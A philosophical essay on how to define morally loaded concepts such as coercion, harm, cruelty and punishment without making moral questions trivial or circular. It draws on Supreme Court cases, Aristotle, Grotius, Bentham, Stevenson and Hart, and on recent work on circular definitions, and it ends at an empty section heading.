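# Defining morally loaded concepts without circularity

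## Morally loaded concepts and what it is to define one

A morally loaded concept is one whose use normally conveys a moral judgement as well as a description. For example, someone who says that a landlord coerced a tenant into leaving is describing what happened between them and, usually, also complaining about it. Harm, freedom and punishment work in much the same way. Philosophers try to define such words to find out what falls under them and why it matters whether something does. Anyone writing a definition has to decide whether to include the moral judgement. If it is included, nobody can apply the word without having already decided what is wrong, so asking whether coercion is ever right may start to look trivial or circular. But a definition without the judgement may not capture what people were arguing about.

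A dispute in American constitutional law shows the problem. In 2012 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the Affordable Care Act, a 2010 law that expanded Medicaid, the programme through which the federal government and the states pay for the health care of people on low incomes. From 2014, participating states had to cover adults with incomes up to 133% of the federal poverty line. A state that refused could lose its existing Medicaid money as well as the new money. According to KFF's *A Guide to the Supreme Court’s Decision on the ACA’s Medicaid Expansion* (2012), a majority of the justices found this unconstitutionally coercive, in part because the states had not had enough notice to consent to the change. Chief Justice John Roberts called the arrangement "a gun to the head" (excerpted by the UNC School of Government).

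Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented on this point. She argued that Congress had not infringed any state's right to its "existing" funds, because "there are no such funds". The states only expect future Congresses to give them money, and each Congress may spend as it sees fit.

The two justices agreed on what the statute required and what a refusing state stood to lose, but they disagreed about whose money it was. A gunman threatens to take what belongs to the victim. If the Medicaid money already belonged to the states in some sense, the comparison with a gun is fair; if it was Congress's to give or keep, the states had merely received an offer with unwelcome conditions. Ginsburg also doubted that judges could ever measure the pressure on a state, and asked whether it should matter that Florida has no income tax and so could introduce one to replace the lost funds. But more budget figures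 would not have settled who was entitled to the money. The entitlements in this case were constitutional rather than moral, but moral arguments about coercion often get stuck on the same question of who is entitled to what.

### What a definition is

A definition in its standard form equates a term with some defining words. The set of things to which the term applies is its extension, and the most familiar way to attack a definition is to show that it gets the extension wrong. Hitchcock's practical guide, *Definition*, uses the example of "house". Defining a house as a building designed for a single family is too narrow, because it excludes duplexes, which people call houses. Defining it as a building designed for people to live in is too broad, because it includes apartment blocks, which nobody calls houses.

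The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes three grades of success. A definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones, and adequate in sense if it also gives the term the right meaning. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" is only extensionally adequate, since someone else might have been the first president. "Water is H2O" is intensionally adequate, on the usual view that water could not have been anything else, but it does not give the sense of "water", which people understood before there was any chemistry. Morally loaded words cause trouble at the third grade. Even if a list of physical and psychological conditions fitted every cruel act and no others, someone could memorize it and still not know that to call an act cruel is to criticize it.

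People also have different aims when they define a word. Some report how speakers already use it. Such a report is a hypothesis about usage, as Hitchcock points out, and the way people actually talk can refute it. Others stipulate what the word will mean for some purpose and make no claim about what it meant before. If a writer stipulates that a "raimex" is a rational, imaginative, experiencing being (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), nobody can object that raimexes are really something else.

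A third aim is to improve a concept. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the result an explication. The definer keeps the most important uses of a term and stipulates the rest. The standard example is the mathematical definition of the ordered pair of x and y as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This definition has the odd consequence that x is a member of a member of the pair, which nobody had in mind. Mathematicians accept this because the definition preserves the one principle they need, that two pairs are identical exactly when their first components match and their second components match.

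A definition of coercion could likewise preserve what the concept is for and give up some ordinary usage. But while everybody agrees on what ordered pairs have to do, the concept of coercion has several possible purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* records that people commonly take coercion to reduce the victim's freedom, to reduce the victim's responsibility for what follows, and to be a wrong or a violation of rights. A definition that served one of these purposes well might serve another badly, so choosing between them is a substantive decision.

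People can also use a definition to take a position on an issue, which Hitchcock calls advocating. In his example, people who say that only a man and a woman can be married, because that is what "marriage" means, may be reporting a usage and advocating at the same time. Morally loaded words lend themselves to this, because a person who gets an audience to accept a definition of "harm" or "freedom" may have settled much of the moral argument in advance. It is often hard to tell from the definition alone whether someone is reporting a usage, advocating, or doing both.

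### Description and judgement

Some words seem only to describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "square", "wombat", "beer" and "unequal in income" among its examples. Others, such as "good", "bad", "right", "wrong" and "ought", seem to do little but evaluate. Philosophers call the concepts these evaluative words express thin, because someone who calls an act bad judges it but says almost nothing about what sort of act it was.

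Thick concepts have both evaluative content and substantial descriptive content. Cruel, courageous, tactful and selfish are standard examples. Calling an act selfish normally means judging it bad in some way, but an act is selfish only if the agent put herself ahead of others to a significant degree. The label "thick" comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Williams thought that whether such a concept applies depends on how the world is, and that when it does apply, somebody often has a reason to act.

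Not all thick concepts are morally loaded. "Gullible" and "banal" express thick concepts, but the judgements they convey are about thinking and taste, not morals. Philosophers disagree about whether the judgement is part of the meaning of a word like "cruel" or something that speakers regularly convey by using the word, as they might with a tone of voice. Some who hold the second view deny that there are any thick concepts and speak only of loaded words. Philosophers also disagree about whether the description can be separated from the evaluation even in principle. The definition of a morally loaded concept given at the start is meant to fit any of these views, since it requires only that using the concept normally conveys a moral judgement.

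Judgements of wrongness differ in strength too. White (2015), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, begins with a case in which Green tells Brown to stay out of Malibu or be sorry. Brown has every reason to believe the threat and stays away. Most people will think that Green has done something wrong, but White allows that some background might make the threat permissible. If Brown goes to Malibu to stalk Green's brother, for example, then perhaps Green was entitled to make the threat, though it was still the kind of act that needs such an excuse.

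An act is pro tanto wrong if it is wrong in one respect, so that it needs a justification but may have one. It is wrong all things considered if it is wrong once every relevant reason has been weighed. (White, like many writers, uses "prima facie" instead of "pro tanto", but "prima facie" can also mean that something merely looks wrong at first sight.) Most people who call coercion wrong must mean that it is pro tanto wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion observes, few believe that it is never justified, since it seems that no society could do without some authorized coercion, and bringing up small children without any would be difficult.

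### From killing to murder

Loaded words carry different amounts of judgement, and it helps to put a few of them in order.

The word "killing" carries no moral load, or almost none. To kill is to cause death, and people kill weeds, bacteria, wasps and sometimes armed attackers. Someone who hears that a neighbour has killed a man may assume the killing was wrong, but that assumption comes from the listener's beliefs about killings. The word itself leaves open whether the act was wrong, so it still makes sense to ask.

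If something harmed a person, it was bad for that person, which is an evaluation but not yet a moral one. A baker who opens a better shop across the street from an existing bakery may, on one ordinary way of talking, do real harm to its owner, but most people would not think the newcomer had wronged anybody. "Harm" probably gets its moral load from the further belief, which nearly everyone shares, that making other people worse off requires some justification.

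To call something cruel is to judge the act, or the person who did it, as well as the condition of the victim. The new baker was not cruel. Cruelty is a particular kind of badness that has to do with other people's suffering, although it is notoriously hard to state what all the ways of being cruel have in common without using the word again. The judgement can also fall short of a final verdict, since people sometimes say that a remark was cruel and that somebody had to make it.

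In everyday use, calling a killing "murder" seems to imply that it was wrong, all things considered. If the killing turns out to have been justified, it wasn't murder. "It was murder, but he was right to do it" therefore sounds like a joke, a mistake, or a speaker using somebody else's word. A lawyer, however, may call a killing murder and mean only that it meets the conditions in a statute. The lawyer can then add without strain that the conspirators who murdered the tyrant did the right thing.

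The test used here, adding "and was it wrong?" to see whether the question still makes sense, is crude. The question might sound silly because wrongness is part of the word's meaning, or only because everybody already thinks such acts are wrong. Gerald Dworkin makes a similar point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002). Paternalism is interference with people against their will and for their own good. Some people condemn a policy by calling it paternalistic, but Dworkin notes that this does not establish that the term itself is evaluative.

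The position of coercion on this scale is much less settled than that of killing or murder. "Justified coercion" does not sound like a contradiction, which suggests that "coercion" carries less moral judgement than "murder", but it plainly carries more than "killing". "Punishment" is different because the judgement it most obviously conveys is about the person punished, who is supposed to have done something wrong. People often complain of unjust punishments without any sense of paradox. "Freedom" is loaded in the opposite direction, since speakers mostly use it for things they approve of and so complain about its loss.

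### Two definitions of one word

A moralized definition is one that nobody can apply without a prior judgement about rights, duties or wrongs. A non-moralized definition needs no such judgement. Anderson draws this distinction for coercion in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, and coercion supplies a convenient pair. Neither of these is a complete account of the concept:

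- *Moralized:* a threat is coercive if carrying it out would leave the person worse off than that person has a right to be.
- *Non-moralized:* a threat is coercive if carrying it out would leave the person worse off than that person would have been in the normal course of events.

Both definitions compare the threatened situation with a baseline situation, and they differ only in how one finds that baseline. The moralized definition requires knowing what the person has a right to, while the non-moralized one requires only knowing or predicting what would otherwise have happened.

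The difference can matter a great deal, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978). Paul Lewis Hayes faced trial in Kentucky over a forged check for $88.30, an offense that carried two to ten years in prison. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years if Hayes pleaded guilty. Otherwise, he would return to the grand jury and seek an indictment under the state's Habitual Criminal Act, which carried a mandatory life sentence because Hayes had two earlier felony convictions. Hayes refused and was sentenced to life in prison. Nobody disputed that the evidence for the heavier charge was sound or that the prosecutor had possessed it from the beginning.

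The threat seems coercive on the non-moralized definition, because Hayes was facing ten years at most until the prosecutor threatened him with something far worse. On the moralized definition, the answer depends on whether Hayes had a right not to face the life sentence, and the justices split five to four on that. They were deciding whether the prosecutor had denied Hayes due process of law, not what "coercion" means, but their reasons bear directly on the baseline. The majority reasoned that Hayes was "properly chargeable" as a habitual offender, so the prosecutor had threatened only what the law allowed. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, would have held the state to the charge it was originally content to bring. Justice Lewis Powell inferred that the prosecutor had thought a life sentence unreasonable for this defendant, and had then sought one anyway to discourage Hayes from going to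 trial.

The non-moralized definition gives an answer without all this argument, but that doesn't show it is the better definition. The majority also remarked that the case would be no different in practice if the prosecutor had charged Hayes as a habitual offender at the outset and then offered to drop the charge. On the non-moralized definition, it might be very different. Life imprisonment would then be what Hayes could expect in the normal course of events, so the same choice between the same two sentences would no longer involve a coercive threat. Many people will find it hard to believe that coercion could depend on whether the prosecutor files the charge before or after offering the deal.

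Philosophers have had the same argument about plea bargaining in general. Kenneth Kipnis compared the defendant to a gunman's victim, since both must choose between a certain smaller loss and the risk of a much larger one. Brunk, in *The Problem of Voluntariness and Coercion in the Negotiated Plea*, replied that a negotiated plea need not be involuntary, although the conditions under which prosecutors bargain often make it so. Brunk noted that both sides accept that threatening defendants with harsher treatment for going to trial undermines a plea. They disagree about whether offers of leniency do so too, and about what counts as a threat or an offer.

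It can be hard to tell whether a definition is moralized. Dworkin's analysis of paternalism looks non-moralized. Paternalism, on this analysis, is interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent and only because the interference is supposed to benefit them. But Dworkin counts withholding information that the person has a right to have as a clear case of interference. To apply the definition to a doctor who keeps quiet about a diagnosis, one must first decide what patients have a right to know, which is a moral judgement. Dworkin accepts that the concept is to this extent not purely descriptive. Anderson also grants that a wholly non-moralized account of coercion may be impossible, but thinks the distinction would survive as a matter of degree, because some definitions would still rely on fewer and less contentious moral claims than others.

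## The objection that the question is trivial or circular

Suppose two people disagree about whether harmful acts are ever justified, and they decide to settle what "harmful" means before they go any further. This sounds like a sensible precaution. According to a familiar objection, though, any definition they choose will spoil the argument they were about to have:

1. Either wrongness is part of the meaning of "harmful" or it isn't.
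2. If it is, so that "harmful" means something like "wrongfully damaging", then harmful acts are never justified. An act that turned out to be justified would not have been wrongful, and so would not have been harmful in the first place. The answer is no by definition.
3. On the same definition, nobody can know that an act is harmful without already knowing that it is wrong. Its harmfulness therefore cannot be evidence of its wrongness.
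4. If wrongness is not part of the meaning, the question is open, but the subject has changed. People who asked about harmful acts had a complaint in mind, and the neutral word contains no complaint.

So the question has a trivial answer, or the reasoning is circular, or the answer is about something else. The same argument works with "coercive" or "cruel" in place of "harmful". But each of the four premises is too strong.

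### Testing the premises

The second premise depends on whether the definition of "harmful" includes being wrong all things considered or only pro tanto wrong. Suppose harmful acts are those that are damaging and wrong all things considered. A justified act is one that is not wrong all things considered, so no harmful act could be justified, and the answer is trivial. But if harmful acts are those that are damaging and pro tanto wrong, a harmful act can be justified, because an act can be pro tanto wrong without being wrong all things considered.

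For example, a fire crew blows up an undamaged house because the whole street will burn otherwise. The crew has deliberately destroyed someone's home, so it needs a justification, and it may well have one. The meaning of "harmful" doesn't settle whether it does. That depends on how many houses were at risk, whether there was time to try anything else, and perhaps on whether the city will pay for a new house.

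The philosopher Antony Flew made a similar point about "unjust", which sounds even more like a final verdict. J. D. Mabbott had argued that punishing a criminal merely as an example to others is unjust, and concluded directly from this that only a broken law can justify a punishment. In *The Justification of Punishment*, Flew (1954) objected that these are different claims. Excellent consequences cannot make a punishment just, but someone might still think that they justify the injustice.

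The pro tanto definition does make one question trivial: whether harmful acts need justification. Some people think that a baker who takes a rival's customers has nothing to justify. On this definition, they must say that the rival was not harmed, because any harm would need justification. That is awkward if the rival is now bankrupt, but being unable to ask whether harmful acts are ever right would be worse.

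Even where a word does mean wrong all things considered, as "murder" seems to, the trivial answer settles very little. Flew imagines an exchange about the General Will, Rousseau's term for what a people wills for its common good. The questioner knows how to recognize the General Will and asks whether it is always morally sound. The reply is that it is, by definition. The questioner then has to ask how to recognize the General Will in this new sense. Defining harmful acts as wrongful ones has the same effect. People who could tell which acts were harmful, and wondered which of those were wrong, can now be certain that all harmful acts are wrong but have to ask which acts are harmful.

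The third premise, about evidence, is right for anyone who has to apply the word first-hand. A person trying to work out whether an act was wrong can't do so by first establishing that it was "wrongfully damaging". But people often learn that an act was harmful or cruel from someone else who has already made the moral judgement. If a trustworthy friend reports that a colleague said something cruel at a meeting, the listener has evidence that the colleague behaved badly, even without knowing what the remark was.

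The weaker, pro tanto definition also helps answer the charge of circularity, because calling the demolition of the house harmful requires judging only that there is a moral case against it. Whether the demolition was wrong on balance is a further question, so the harm can be evidence that it was wrong without guaranteeing that conclusion. The circularity returns only when two people disagree about whether there is any moral case against the act, since calling it harmful then just repeats one side's opinion.

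The charge of changing the subject, in the fourth premise, depends on the assumption that a complaint is lost unless it is part of the word's meaning. But if "harm" gets its moral load from the common belief that making other people worse off requires justification, people who hold that belief lose nothing when the word is defined neutrally. They can still complain, and they can defend the belief openly if someone questions it. Critics may answer that "makes someone worse off" groups bakers with muggers, and that nobody ever wanted to know whether acts in such a broad class are justified. That may be a good criticism of this particular definition, but it concerns which acts the definition covers and would not apply to a neutral definition that fitted better. G. E. Moore's claim that no description could ever give the meaning of "good" is more sweeping and would need a separate argument.

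That leaves the first premise, which offers only two options, though there are at least three others. A definition might include only pro tanto wrongness. Speakers might regularly use a word to convey a judgement that is not part of its strict meaning. Or a definition might refer to what somebody *believes* to be wrong without endorsing or rejecting that belief, an option that has proved important in defining punishment.

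### Names that already imply badness

Philosophers noticed long ago that the names of some acts seem to settle whether the acts are right. In Book II, chapter 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, after explaining that virtue lies in a mean between too much and too little, Aristotle adds that some feelings and actions have no mean, because their names already imply badness. His examples are spite, shamelessness and envy among the feelings, and adultery, theft and murder among the actions. He says that no one can commit adultery rightly by choosing the right woman, time and way.

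The trivial answer is useful here because it prevents a silly application of the theory, but it doesn't help anyone who doubts whether a particular act deserves the name. Aristotle knew this, and observes in the *Rhetoric* (I.13) that defendants often admit what they did and dispute only the prosecutor's word for it. For example, they admit that they took something but deny that they stole it.

The acts on Aristotle's list also differ in how we identify them. Deciding whether a killing was murder may require deciding whether it was justified, but one can establish adultery from a marriage record and a witness. "Adultery is always wrong" therefore seems to be a real moral claim, and one could test it against the case of a married woman who sleeps with her jailer to get the other prisoners out. If Aristotle is right that even she acts wrongly, the meaning of "adultery" is not the only reason.

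The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius deliberately put a moral judgement into his definition of lying. In *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), he held that a falsehood is a lie, in the strict sense in which lying is wrong, only if it violates a right of the person who hears it. That right is the freedom to judge, which speakers owe one another by a kind of tacit agreement. Grotius thought that small children do not have this right, hearers can give it up, and a weightier right can override it, so someone who utters a falsehood to save an innocent life need not be lying.

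Grotius can therefore permit many falsehoods and still say that lying is always wrong. That rule has become trivial, and anyone who wants to apply it must first find out what the hearer had a right to. But Grotius bases the permissions on a theory of where that right comes from and how people lose it, which his definition summarizes. In 1797, Immanuel Kant defined a lie as an intentionally untrue statement to another person, and held that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer asking where the victim is hiding. Answering Kant would have required an argument about the hearer's right, because quoting Grotius's definition would not have refuted him.

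Jeremy Bentham complained about people who skip that argument. His *Book of Fallacies* (1824), a catalogue of bad political reasoning, has a chapter on what he called question-begging appellatives. He noticed that many things have a neutral name, a name that praises them and a name that condemns them. A politician who wants to block a reform would look foolish attacking an "improvement", so he calls it an "innovation" instead. Both words describe something new, but in Bentham's day "innovation" had come to mean something bad as well. The politician can therefore condemn the reform without arguing against it. This is the circularity of the third premise in practice. The politician offers the name as a reason to think the reform is bad, but his listeners must already think it is bad to accept that the name fits.

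The American philosopher Charles Stevenson explained why such moves succeed. His essay "Persuasive Definitions" (*Mind*, 1938, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*) distinguishes a word's conceptual meaning, roughly what it describes, from its emotive meaning, roughly the attitudes people express and arouse by using it. Someone who gives a persuasive definition changes the word's conceptual meaning but keeps its emotive meaning, in order to redirect people's attitudes.

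Stevenson imagines a community in which "cultured" originally meant well read and acquainted with the arts. People admired these qualities, and in time the word became a compliment. Then someone who cared more about imaginative sensitivity announced that this was the true meaning of "culture". Nobody had used the word that way before, but listeners who accepted the definition transferred some of their admiration to imaginative sensitivity. Stevenson called this kind of definition persuasive, and he considered the words "true" and "real" good signs of one. Another of his examples is Bentham's definition of justice, which makes a just law one that contributes to the greatest happiness of the greatest number.

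Stevenson accepted that persuasion was sometimes fine, but he thought people should not mistake it for proof. He also did not dismiss the resulting disputes as merely verbal. Suppose one person calls a law "just" if it has consequences A and B, and another calls it "just" if it has consequences B and C. They find that a particular law leads to A and B but not to C. The first person calls the law just, the second calls it unjust, and each is right in his own sense of the word. They may still go on arguing, because one favours the law and the other opposes it. The same could happen with "harmful". People who define the word differently may still be disagreeing about the same question, what to condemn, and this weakens the charge of changing the subject.

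### Punishing the innocent

Philosophers have debated this most thoroughly in the case of punishment. Utilitarians justify punishment by its good effects, mainly the crimes it prevents. Their critics reply that this reasoning would sometimes justify punishing innocent people. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, quotes E. F. Carritt's version of this reply. If a very cruel crime became common and nobody could catch the criminals, it might be highly expedient to hang an innocent man as an example, provided everyone thought him guilty.

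One way to answer Carritt is to look up the word. Flew had proposed that a standard case of punishment meets five conditions, and the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart adapted them into what Thomsen (2022), in *What is punishment?*, calls arguably the classical definition in the field. On Hart's version, punishment

- involves pain or other consequences that people normally consider unpleasant;
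- is for an offence against legal rules;
- is of an actual or supposed offender, for that offence;
- is the intentional work of human beings other than the offender;
- comes from an authority that the legal system itself has set up.

If punishment has to be for an offence, utilitarians seem to have a quick answer to their critics. Anthony Quinton argued in 1954 that suffering is properly described as punishment only if the person suffering is guilty, and that the supposed moral doctrine that only the guilty should be punished is really a remark about the meaning of a word. Benn agreed in *An Approach to the Problems of Punishment*, saying that "punishment of the innocent", in the primary sense of "punishment", is "a logical impossibility". He said that utilitarian theories of punishment are theories of punishment, not of every technique that involves suffering.

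Benn did consider what people might mean by "punishing the innocent". They might mean framing someone, which Benn condemned because it is a lie and because it treats an innocent person differently from others for no relevant reason. Or they might just mean making an innocent person suffer, as when a government detains members of a subversive party without charge, which Benn thought was not always wrong. These are moral arguments, and they do not follow from the meaning of "punishment". The critics had wanted to know whether a utilitarian is entitled to make the first argument when the lie would do more good than harm.

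Hart called the appeal to the word the "definitional stop" in "Prolegomenon to the Principles of Punishment" (1959), and rejected it. Gardner (2008) sets out the reasons in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*. The first is that the claim about meaning is false. Courts punish innocent people by mistake, and rulers have often punished whole groups for what one member did. A court can even punish somebody it knows had a good excuse. These acts may be immoral, but calling them punishments is not a contradiction. Hart's definition leaves room for them because, as Thomsen notes, he offered it only as an account of the "standard or central case".

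Hart's more important reason was that the definitional stop evades the question. Even if only the guilty can, by definition, be punished, it still makes sense to ask why a society should maintain a practice with that restriction when it could instead detain and treat dangerous people whether or not they had done anything. Barbara Wootton, a British social scientist and magistrate, thought that the concern with guilt and innocence was exactly what made punishment irrational. Telling someone like Wootton that compulsory treatment of the innocent would not be punishment doesn't answer her, because she could agree and still reject punishment.

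Benn had already used the same argument against someone else's suggestion that having punishments is part of what it means to be a legal system. He replied that we could still ask why we should have systems of precisely that sort. His reply seems right, but it counts equally against his own remark about logical impossibility.

Rawls handled the matter better. He agreed that "punishment" presupposes guilt, but thought the real question was whether utilitarians are committed to making innocent people suffer for the good of society, "whether or not one calls this punishment". So he coined the word "telishment" for an institution that lets officials arrange the trial and condemnation of an innocent man when they think this would serve society best, though only during a wave of offences like the one he is charged with. Rawls argued that it would be hard to keep any check on the officials. Nobody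 could tell whether a convict had been punished or telished, or whether to feel sorry for him, and people would wonder when their own turn might come. He concluded that a utilitarian justification of telishment was most unlikely.

As Gardner notes, many writers have objected that in an extreme enough case, the benefits of condemning an innocent person might outweigh even these costs. But Rawls and his critics are at least disagreeing about the right question, which is whether condemning an innocent person could be justified. That question still needs an answer even if we stop using the word "punishment".

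The definitional stop would also make Hart's own moral view impossible to state. According to Gardner, Hart thought that the rule against punishing the innocent might have to give way in extreme circumstances, but insisted that this would sacrifice a separate value, not just exchange a smaller amount of welfare for a larger one. On this view, punishing an innocent person is pro tanto wrong and, very occasionally, justified. Many people will disagree with Hart, but they cannot do so if the words "punishing an innocent person" have no possible application.

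Retributivists, who think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not any good comes of it, have also been tempted to rely on definitions. F. H. Bradley, describing what he took to be the ordinary person's view, wrote that "Punishment is punishment, only where it is deserved" and that to inflict it for any other reason is "a gross immorality". Flew thought this confused a truth about a word with a moral claim. If punishment is deserved by definition, undeserved suffering cannot be an immoral punishment, because it is not a punishment. This criticism is slightly unfair to Bradley. Flew's quotation leaves out the end of the sentence, where Bradley adds that the act is then "not what it pretends to be". Bradley could consistently have meant that it is both a fraud and a crime. But the definition shows only that it is a fraud and does not explain why it is also a crime.

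Flew compared attempts to justify punishment from the concept alone to the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the concept of God. He allowed that ordinary words often have popular moral convictions built into them, so an appeal to the concept may amount to an appeal to those convictions. That argument is better than it first appears, but the convictions themselves are open to dispute. Flew's remedy was to list the criteria for punishment at the beginning, so that nobody could introduce what he called "definitional jokers" later.

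Thomsen suggests a more modest defence of the restricted definition. People who confine "punishment" to the guilty might say that they are only separating two topics, because the difference between them matters morally. This is fine, provided that they go on to discuss the second topic.

### Perceived wrongdoing

It may seem to follow that moral notions have no place in the definition of punishment. MirzaeiGhazi (2024), in *Punishment Moralism*, calls this view punishment positivism and mentions two reasons people give for it. They want to avoid confusing what punishment is with what would justify it, and they do not want to presuppose that it can be justified. The second concern is warranted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment*, philosophers and lawyers often assume that punishment must have some justification, when it may have none, as abolitionists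 argue.

MirzaeiGhazi rejects the popular view that Bradley described, but denies that the definitional stop is a good argument for positivism. On the alternative MirzaeiGhazi calls punishment moralism, punishment is a response to *perceived* wrongdoing. This definition is purely descriptive, and therefore non-moralized, although nobody could understand it without the concept of wrongness. An anthropologist who reports that some villagers punished a man for working on the Sabbath has to know that the villagers thought this was wrong, but she does not have to think so herself.

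Mentioning a belief without sharing it had precedents. Hart wrote of an "actual or supposed offender", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes legal punishment as the imposition of something burdensome on "a supposed offender for a supposed crime". MirzaeiGhazi adds that the belief is a moral one and belongs to the nature of punishment.

Defining punishment as a response to a perceived wrong avoids most of the original objection. The question "is punishment ever justified?" is not trivial, because the perceived wrong may not have been a wrong, and even a real wrong may call for forgiveness or treatment instead. The definition is not circular either, because anyone can find out what the villagers believe before judging what they did. The charge that it changes the subject is also weak. A fine and a tax can cost a person the same amount, but a fine usually carries an accusation,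 which is a large part of what people mind about being fined. A definition of punishment that left out the accusation would be incomplete.

It is less clear whose perception counts. In Carritt's case, the officials know that the man they hang is innocent, while the public believes he is guilty. If the punisher has to perceive the wrongdoing, the officials are not punishing him, and the definitional stop again applies to the case that started the argument. If the public's perception is enough, they are punishing him as long as the deception works. Flew and Hart wrote "supposed" without saying who must suppose it. Perhaps it is enough that the officials *present* the hanging as a response to wrongdoing, which would let Carritt call it punishment, as he wanted to. A judge who passes sentence under a law he thinks absurd raises a similar difficulty. Flew thought that punishments under immoral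 laws were still punishments, but a definition in terms of perceived wrongdoing can agree only if the perception can belong to someone other than the judge, such as the legislature. None of this seems fatal, because Hart's reply is still available: whatever we call these acts, we can ask whether they are right.

Choosing a definition like this one can also be a moral decision, even when applying it is not. Donelson (2016), in *Cruel and Unusual What?*, proposes that American courts count as punishment all significant harm that state officials cause out of retributive intent, and most of the significant harm that people suffer because the state seeks retribution. A court could look for retributive intent without approving of it. But Donelson recommends the definition because it tracks relevant moral and political considerations, and does not claim that it follows the dictionary.

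Donelson's definition also contains the word "harm", which referring to people's beliefs doesn't help define. Whether an act is punishment depends partly on what the people doing it have in mind, so it is natural for a definition of punishment to mention their beliefs, but an act can be harmful whatever anyone believes about it. If harmful acts were those that somebody perceived as wrongfully damaging, a mining company that poisoned a river would harm nobody until someone noticed and objected, however ill the people downstream had already become.

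## Circular definitions and when they are a fault

Defining harm by what people perceive as wrongful gives the wrong answer about the mining company, but it avoids circularity. The size of that advantage depends on what "circular" means, because people use the word for three different faults.

A definition may use the term it defines. For example, "Coercion is making people do things by coercive means" would not help anyone who didn't know what coercion was.

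Applying some definitions requires already knowing whether the term applies. Suppose we define a cruel remark as one that its victim knows is cruel. Nobody can know something false, so we must establish that the remark was cruel before we can establish that the victim knows it was. Two definitions can together create the same problem even if neither contains the term it defines. If coercion is defined as the removal of freedom, and freedom as the absence of coercion, someone who has only these two definitions cannot apply either.

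A justification can rely on the claim it is meant to support. For example, a man says that a union's boycott was wrong because it was coercive. When someone asks why it was coercive and not just hard bargaining, he answers that it was wrong to put that kind of pressure on the company. G. A. Cohen accused libertarians of reasoning in a similar circle by defining freedom in terms of property rights and then defending property rights by appeal to freedom.

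This third fault occurs in arguments. McKeon (2015), in *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question*, looks for it across all of an argument's premises, including indirect premises that support the stated ones. The man states only that the boycott was coercive, but he relies indirectly on his conclusion that it was wrong.

Some circular justifications may be unavoidable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston argued plausibly that nobody can show that perception or memory is reliable without relying on it at some point. But the man arguing about a boycott doesn't have that excuse, because he could argue in plenty of other ways.

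### Tests for a harmful circle

The logician I. L. Humberstone separated the first two faults in "Two Types of Circularity" (1997). An account of a concept is *analytically* circular if it uses that concept to state when the concept applies. It is *inferentially* circular if any argument from the stated conditions to the conclusion that the concept applies would be circular. An analytically circular account cannot explain a concept wholly in other terms, but people may still be able to use it to find out what falls under the concept if it is not also inferentially circular.

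Whether a circular definition is faulty can depend on a single word. If a remark is cruel if and only if its victim *believes* that it is cruel, "cruel" still appears on both sides, but we can find out what the victim believes by asking her, without first deciding whether the remark is cruel. Humberstone called this kind of context protective. "Knows" does not create a protective context, because the victim can know that the remark is cruel only if it is cruel.

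A definition can pass this test and still be wrong. The one with "believes" makes victims infallible, so any comment on a colleague's spelling would be cruel if he believed it was. Asking more people doesn't solve the problem. *Response-Dependence* (Yates, 2008), a survey of theories that explain properties such as colours and values by the responses things cause in us, quotes Simon Blackburn. He wrote that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, that would not make it permissible: "it just means that everyone has deteriorated".

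Consulting only good judges of cruelty, the obvious repair, makes the definition inferentially circular again if good judges are the people who reliably recognize cruelty, because nobody can pick them out without first knowing which remarks are cruel. Yates gives a parallel for shape that is true but doesn't help anyone find squares: something is square if and only if it looks square to people who can identify shapes accurately by sight, in conditions that allow them to do so.

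To avoid such trivial accounts, Crispin Wright and others require a description of the judges and conditions that doesn't just mean the judges get the answer right. For cruelty, we might describe the judges as "calm, well informed and impartial". It is hard to be confident that such people would notice all cruelty, and their calmness may contribute to their missing some.

Yates also reports Wright's deeper worry that if what is good depends on what people judge to be good, their judgement seems to have no definite content unless something has already settled what "good" applies to. Similarly, we can ask the victim whether she believes the remark was cruel, but we won't understand her answer unless we understand "cruel". Yates answers part of this worry by arguing that the circle is only in the concepts. That people judge something good is a psychological fact, so being good could consist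 in a disposition to produce such judgements, even if nobody could learn the word "good" from that definition.

Burgess (2008), in *When is circularity in definitions benign?*, asked what people can do with a definition. On Burgess's criterion, a definition is useless if it can neither teach us a new word nor show us anything about how to apply one. Applying a word includes ruling cases out as well as confirming them, and this makes the definition of cruelty with "knows" half useful. We cannot use it to confirm that a remark was cruel. But we can use it to rule cruelty out, because a victim who did not even think the remark cruel cannot have known that it was. (This also shows that the definition is a bad one, since some victims don't notice.)

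Burgess distinguished definitions that can teach a concept to beginners from those that illuminate a concept people already have, and saw no reason why every definition should do both. One of Burgess's examples is the view that something is red if it appears red to suitable observers in normal circumstances. A person blind from birth could not learn what red is from this, but it correctly implies that what the person lacks is the experience of seeing red. Burgess thought a non-circular definition would hide this. A psychopath might learn very little from a similar account of cruelty, but it could still correctly describe what he lacks.

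Rosanna Keefe had taken up the same question in "When Does Circularity Matter?" (2002). Building on Humberstone's ideas, Keefe asked whether an account of something could mention that very thing and still do what philosophical accounts are supposed to do, and found a surprisingly wide variety of accounts that could. Whether circularity does harm therefore depends on the account's purpose. One view, for example, holds that an act is blameworthy if and only if blame is an appropriate response to it, and that blaming people involves judging that they did something blameworthy. A juror can't use this view to work out whether a defendant is blameworthy, but a philosopher can conclude from it that no act is blameworthy if blame would be inappropriate.

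### Revising a guess

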